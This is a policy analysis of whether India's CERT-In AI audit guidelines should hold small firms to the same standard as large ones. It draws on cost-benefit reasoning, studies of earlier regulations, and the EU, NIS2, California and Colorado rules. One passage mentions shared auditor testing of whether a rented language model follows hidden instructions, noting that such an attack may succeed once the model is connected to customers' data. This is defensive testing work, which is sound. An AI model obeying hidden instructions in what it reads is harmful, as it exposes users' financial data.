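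Tyagi and Chandola wanted regulators in each industry to require security assessments of AI systems in critical sectors, before a system goes into use and after significant updates. CERT-In's guidelines are broader, covering every sector and even low-risk systems. Under the column's proposal, a startup selling a photo-editing app would probably need no assessment, while one selling credit scores to banks would need one before launch.

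They also described how SEBI lets smaller institutions share security operations centres instead of each paying for its own monitoring team, and recommended adapting similar arrangements to AI. Of these October comments, this comes closest to a proposal for small firms, and it would lower their costs without exempting them. Tyagi is obviously attached to SEBI's methods, though SEBI introduced this framework in 2024, after he had left.

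### Old complaints and new ones

Most of the earlier complaints could apply to the AI audit guidelines with little change.

| Complaint | Who has made it | What it would apply to now |
|---|---|---|
| The deadline is too short | ITI and other trade groups, May 2022 | Six-hour reporting of AI incidents |
| Too many incidents count | ITI, May 2022 | The duty to report every AI-related security incident |
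| Indian rules are stricter than companies' global practice | Trade groups, May 2022; Kaushik, on the May 2026 blueprint | Six-hour reporting, and records that foreign AI suppliers may not provide |
| Small firms bear a heavier burden | Those who asked CERT-In to give MSMEs more time in 2022; Shah, June 2026 | The nine-domain audit and the uniform rules for high-risk systems |
| Periodic audits miss fast-moving threats | Tyagi and Chandola, October 2026 | Yearly audits of AI systems |

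The complaint about small firms has changed least since 2022, when people asked for more time. A request to exempt startups from part of a security standard would go further.

Startups could raise some objections specific to AI, although no company or trade body is known to have made them against these guidelines. A startup could object that a security audit shouldn't cover bias, or that it can't trace the training data of a model it rents, a problem related to the questions about multiple vendors in DSCI's liability guide. It could also ask how CERT-In weighs the factors that decide a system's risk tier. That question may matter more to a small firm than the no-exemption statement, because the uniform rules apply only to high-risk or critical systems.

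## Should small firms with high-risk AI meet the same standard as large ones?

An auditor should probably test a small firm's high-risk AI system as thoroughly as a large firm's, but there is much less reason to require the same paperwork or starting date. CERT-In's published reasons are about AI audits in general, so the case for or against equal treatment has to rest on how high-risk systems cause harm and what happened when other governments faced the same choice.

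### Does harm depend on the size of the firm?

When a faulty model denies someone a loan, that person loses the same loan whether the model's maker has 25 employees or 25,000. The harm to each person depends on what the system decides, what data it holds and whether anyone can reverse the result. If auditors examined startups' models less closely, the applicants those models score would have weaker protection, and most would never know which company had scored them.

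The best reply is that total harm depends on how many people a system affects, while the cost of an audit mostly doesn't. Suppose audits and specialist tests cost ₹22 lakh a year, roughly the earlier estimate for the credit-scoring startup, and cut the yearly chance of a data leak by one percentage point. If a leak costs each person ₹5,000, this work is worth ₹50 per person per year and pays for itself at 44,000 people. The yearly benefit is ₹10 crore for a bank with two million borrowers but only ₹1 lakh for a startup with 2,000 users, where the work costs 22 times what it saves.

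Those figures are invented, and the result would be very different if the 2,000 users wore insulin pumps. The reply still supports relief for systems that affect few people, but not for small firms in general. The credit-scoring startup would get none, because it handles 800,000 applications a year. CERT-In already considers the scale of the data when it sets a risk tier, and it could give that factor more weight without mentioning firm size.

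### Small suppliers and small subsidiaries

A small supplier can also give an attacker a way into its customers' systems, as in the earlier example of a startup that sells fraud detection to 40 banks. In its 2026 guidelines for technology providers, CERT-In warned that attackers were using AI to scale up supply-chain attacks.

If the credit-scoring startup were exempt, its 12 lenders would not trust the exemption, and each would carry out its own version of the same check. Banks have the staff to do this, but the startup would have to answer all 12 checks. One audit that every lender accepts would be cheaper for the startup.

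Supporters of a single standard also worry that a large company would put its riskiest product into a small subsidiary. Lawmakers can prevent this by counting related companies together. India's definition of a startup already excludes a firm split off from an existing business, and the EU denies one of its concessions to small firms that have partner or linked enterprises. A bank could still buy a risky model from an independent startup to take advantage of the startup's audit exemption. That would shift the risk just as effectively and be harder to prevent.

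### Fixed costs, incumbents and concealment

The main argument against a single standard is that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. By the earlier estimates, the credit-scoring startup would spend about 13 times as large a share of its revenue on compliance as a firm with a hundred times its sales. The larger firm can offer the same assurance for less and sign the contract while the startup is still looking for an auditor. An established company may therefore welcome a strict rule it would have opposed as a startup.

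An audit may win a startup its first contract with a bank. Banks and other cautious businesses can't easily judge an unknown company's model, and an independent auditor's report partly makes up for the missing track record. An audit does little to help a startup sell a health app to the public, since few users will ask to see the report.

A rule that a firm can't afford to follow may also produce paperwork instead of security. A founder without ₹42 lakh to spend could copy another company's governance policy, or pay an employee to approve the model's decisions without reading them and call the system moderate-risk. The founder could also avoid looking for intrusions, since the company can't report what it hasn't noticed. Large companies do these things too, and lowering the standard would only change what a dishonest firm has to fake. But an honest founder who is three months behind has a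 reason to hide it only if admitting it would hurt the company, so there is an argument for giving firms time to correct a failure before punishing them.

### What studies of earlier regulations found

No known study has measured what AI security audits cost Indian firms of different sizes. The closest evidence comes from American and European rules on other subjects, and it partly supports each side.

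*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates the share of their wage bill that workplaces spend on compliance work. It combines records of the occupations in each workplace with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. The share averaged 1.34% from 2002 to 2014. It was highest in workplaces with around 500 employees and lower in both smaller and larger ones.

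This seems to contradict the idea that the smallest firms suffer most, but small firms' low spending doesn't show what a uniform rule would cost them. American law already exempts them from many rules, and some may not comply. The fall in the share above 500 employees fits the argument about fixed costs. The method also counts only wages, so it would miss the outside auditor's fee, one of the startup's largest expenses under CERT-In's guidelines.

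A study of an audit exemption is more relevant to the Indian guidelines. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required companies listed in the United States to report on their internal financial controls and have an auditor check them. The regulator postponed these requirements for companies whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million. In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (2009), Gao, Wu and Zimmerman found that some of these companies invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders, apparently to stay under the limit.

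An Indian exemption could have a similar effect if it ended at a fixed turnover or number of employees. The effect would probably be weaker, because a startup that hopes to grow tenfold won't stay small to avoid an audit, and most startups have no listed shares to manage. The risk is greater for a family firm with steady sales just below the limit.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018 and covers firms of every size. Two studies found that it hurt smaller companies. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after enforcement began, websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%. Both overall changes had faded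 by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted among advertising suppliers, the group regulators watched most closely.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps halved in the following quarters.

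The first of these results is more useful for India because it is about business customers choosing between suppliers. Lenders worried about AI audits might likewise drop a small credit-scoring company and keep a large one. The app study is a less reliable guide because most apps cost little to launch or abandon, while a company with 12 lenders under contract has good reason to stay in business and comply.

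Neither GDPR study shows what CERT-In's guidelines will do in their present form, because the GDPR carries fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover and the guidelines carry none. The studies would be much more relevant if the government or a sector regulator made the audits compulsory. They also measure only effects on companies and products, so we can't use them to judge whether an exemption would have saved enough apps to justify the lost protection.

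### The EU AI Act: the same duties with shorter forms

The EU's AI Act has the same basic rule as CERT-In's guidelines, since a startup that sells a high-risk system has to meet the Act's requirements for that system. The two differ in how the startup proves compliance. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and extended several concessions.

Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), small and medium-sized enterprises, including startups, may provide their technical documentation on a simplified form. The European Commission has to produce this form, and outside assessors must accept it. A company's quality management system (its written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its product) may be proportionate to its size, but every provider must still "respect the degree of rigour and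 the level of protection required".

CERT-In could adopt nearly all of this without contradicting its statement that small firms get no relaxed standards. The press reports do not say whether it already allows shorter documents.

Small firms also get lower maximum fines. For breaches of most high-risk duties, the Act allows a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For an SME, the limit is whichever is lower, so a startup with €2 million in turnover could pay at most €60,000. Under *Article 62* of the Act, fees for outside assessments must be reduced in line with a small provider's size and market. The European Commission's *Article 62* page also lists training and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where a firm can test a system under an authority's supervision.

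The EU AI Act's reduced fees are of limited value because the Act lets most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves. A startup selling credit scores in Europe, for example, would normally need no outside assessor, even though credit scoring is on the Act's high-risk list. If CERT-In expects an independent audit of every high-risk system, its procedure is stricter than the EU's for credit scoring, and an Indian startup needs a discount more than a European one does.

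The 2026 amendments also extended some concessions to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the SME definition. The EU didn't want growing firms to suddenly face the rules for large enterprises. This responds to the kind of problem that Gao and colleagues found, though it partly just moves the threshold higher. The lower cap on fines doesn't apply to small mid-caps that use AI in a way the Act prohibits.

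None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay covers companies of every size. The EU said technical standards and national authorities were late, making compliance more burdensome than expected. India has no published standard for the nine audit domains beyond CERT-In's own document, so its small firms could make a similar case for more time.

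*What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026), by the trade association ACT, concludes that the amendments addressed several of its members' concerns about disproportionate duties but left gaps. One provision may favour established companies. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin falls under them only if its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2030. A company that began supplying a model to a lender in 2025 could therefore keep supplying it without complying, while a startup that launched a competing model in 2028 would have to comply from launch.

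### NIS2: an exemption with exceptions

NIS2, the EU's main cyber security directive, takes the opposite approach. It covers sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure, but leaves out most firms with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. It still covers some small companies whose failure could affect many others, such as those that issue digital certificates.

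For companies too large to be exempt, size mainly affects how closely authorities supervise them. "Essential" entities are supervised more closely than "important" ones. According to Morrison Foerster's *Easing the NIS2 Burden*, a company in the most critical sectors must generally be larger than an SME to be essential. An SME has fewer than 250 employees and either revenue of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, dated 20 January 2026, would raise the employee limit to 750 and the revenue limit to €150 million. Morrison Foerster note that this would mostly change supervision and leave the security duties largely as they are.

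The proposal would also remove the smallest providers of domain name services, which direct internet traffic to the right servers, according to the European Parliament's *Amending the NIS 2 Directive as regards simplification measures*. Parliament was still preparing its first position in June 2026, according to BILL's *Amending the NIS 2 Directive as regards simplification measures*. In *Proposed amendments to NIS2*, Reed Smith expects a final text in early 2027. For now the original thresholds apply, at least where governments have put the directive into national law. Germany did so only in December 2025, and some countries still hadn't finished in May 2026, according to Bitkom's *NIS-2 Amendments* (2026).

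Small suppliers don't fully escape NIS2, because the companies it covers have to manage risks from their suppliers and so ask them for information about their security. The Commission now plans guidelines on these requests. Eurosmart's *Recommendations on the Proposal Amending Directive (EU) 2022/2555 (NIS2)* (2026) welcomes the plan and asks that industry help write the guidelines so that they are practical and proportionate. An Indian startup exempt from AI audits would probably face similar questions from its customers, without a standard report to send them.

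### California: thresholds of two kinds

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, addresses catastrophic risks from the most capable AI models. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All of them must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

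SB 53 is a weak precedent for exempting startups because even its "small" developers can afford one of the most expensive training runs in the world. The law wouldn't cover the credit-scoring startup at all, since its models are far below the computing threshold. India could borrow the order of the law's two tests, in which the model's power first determines whether a developer is covered, and revenue then determines how much the developer must write down.

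California's new privacy rules on automated decisions are more relevant to ordinary companies. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they take effect on 1 January 2027 and cover a business that meets any of three thresholds: annual revenue of about $28 million, personal information on at least 100,000 people or households, or more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. A 12-person recruitment company with data on 150,000 Californians would be covered, while a 60-person company with data on 5,000 people and $10 million in revenue would be exempt unless it made more than half of that revenue from selling or sharing the data.

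This is close to the relief that the cost-benefit argument supports, since a small firm loses its exemption when it affects many people. But the exemption does not account for how badly each person could be hurt, so an AI system that decided on surgery for 900 patients a year could fall below all three thresholds.

### Colorado: relief for everyone

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have excused deployers, the companies that use an AI system to make decisions, from some duties if they had fewer than 50 employees. That relief is gone (GLACIS, 2026; Alston & Bird, 2026). The Act never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, which starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

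The new law has no exemption based on size, but it is much lighter for everyone. It no longer requires deployers to run a risk management programme or carry out impact assessments. A lender that uses a credit score will have to tell applicants that it uses automated technology, explain a refusal within 30 days, and offer a human review where that is "commercially reasonable". The old carve-out would not have helped the credit-scoring startup, because it covered only companies that used AI, and the startup develops it. Under the new law, the startup would have to give its lenders a description of the model's uses, limits and training data, and keep records for three years, but it would not need an audit.

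Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the attorney general must generally notify a company of any size about a violation it could fix, then wait 60 days before suing. This would help an honest founder who has fallen behind. Companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly have no right to the 60 days, and the provision ends in 2030.

Business groups still want more time. In October, the attorney general's office said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, replied for the US Chamber of Commerce that such a promise doesn't bind future decisions. The Chamber asked for at least 12 months after the final rules, a grace period, or staged dates with the most important duties first. It also complained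 that the state had published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs. The Chamber lobbies for business and would probably dispute an unfavourable estimate, but the complaint is fair. It also applies to India, where CERT-In isn't known to have published an estimate for its AI audits.

| Law | Effect of a firm's size | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Same high-risk duties, with simpler documents, lower fees and lower maximum fines | In force, but high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
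| NIS2 | Most small firms exempt; size also affects how closely authorities supervise the rest | In force, with amendments pending |
| California's SB 53 | Extra duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | Took effect on 1 January 2026 |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Exempt below three thresholds for revenue and data | Start on 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | None | Starts on 1 January 2027 unless a court delays it |

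None of these laws exactly matches a security audit of an AI system, but together they make CERT-In's position look less unusual than its wording suggests. The EU AI Act and Colorado's new law both apply their main duties to small firms. CERT-In stands out because it combines a uniform rule with a demanding audit and, as far as the press has reported, has said nothing about making that audit easier to manage.

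### Helping small firms meet the standard

A government can hold small firms to the same standard as large ones and still pay part of their compliance costs. If India covered half the cost of the startup's audits and specialist tests, the startup would save about ₹11 lakh a year. On the earlier estimates, its compliance costs would fall from 5.3% of revenue to 3.9%. Doing this for 1,000 startups would cost the government about ₹111 crore a year. The saving is modest because the startup would still pay for record-keeping, log storage and night cover.

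Audits could also be more honest if the government chose the auditors and paid them directly, because an auditor who depends on a startup for next year's fee has a reason to be lenient. The main drawback of a subsidy is that it would not ease the shortage of auditors who understand AI, and it could raise their prices if it arrived before more of them had trained.

Templates are cheaper, and because many high-risk startups will have to write the same kinds of document, a good form would spare each of them from working out what CERT-In requires. The EU requires assessors to accept its simplified form, which matters because a template saves little if each customer insists on its own. India has a model in the fixed terms of reference that the National Stock Exchange sets for brokers' security audits. The auditor marks each item as compliant, non-compliant or not applicable, and has to justify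 each "not applicable". An AI version would let a startup skip questions that don't fit its system while leaving a record of why.

Small firms could also share some of the testing. If 30 startups rent the same language model, one auditor could test whether the model alone follows hidden instructions and publish the results, so that 30 auditors don't repeat the same test. Each startup would then pay only for tests of its own prompts, data and connections. Those tests can't be shared, because an attack that fails against the model alone may succeed once a startup connects the model to customers' bank statements.

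Regulators can also help small firms by making their suppliers cooperate. The credit-scoring startup can't inspect its rented model and has little power to demand documents from the developer. Under the EU AI Act, a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide, and the 2026 amendments added a fine for failing to do so. The Act exempts some free, open-source tools, but not general-purpose AI models. Such a duty could help a small firm more than a subsidy, because money alone doesn't let the firm document a model it can't inspect. CERT-In has no obvious way to impose this duty through guidelines alone.

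Phasing in the deadlines would cost the government almost nothing and would allow for the shortage of auditors. CERT-In could start with critical systems and then move to high-risk ones, or it could require the security tests in the first year and the full documentation in the second. The second option is safer than giving small firms a later date for everything, as CERT-In did in 2022, because the people who use a startup's model would get the most important protection first.

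India isn't known to offer any of these forms of help for AI audits. The government does provide training, and by July 2026, 1,470 participants from 345 organisations had taken part in cyber security exercises, according to *India's Cybersecurity Measures Against AI Threats*. It also subsidises computing power through a scheme with more than 38,000 AI processors, according to PIB, but neither measure pays for an audit. CERT-In's *Advisories* page lists a second version of its technical guidance on recording a system's AI components, which could supply part of an audit template. CERT-In would have to set a date for audits before it could phase them in.
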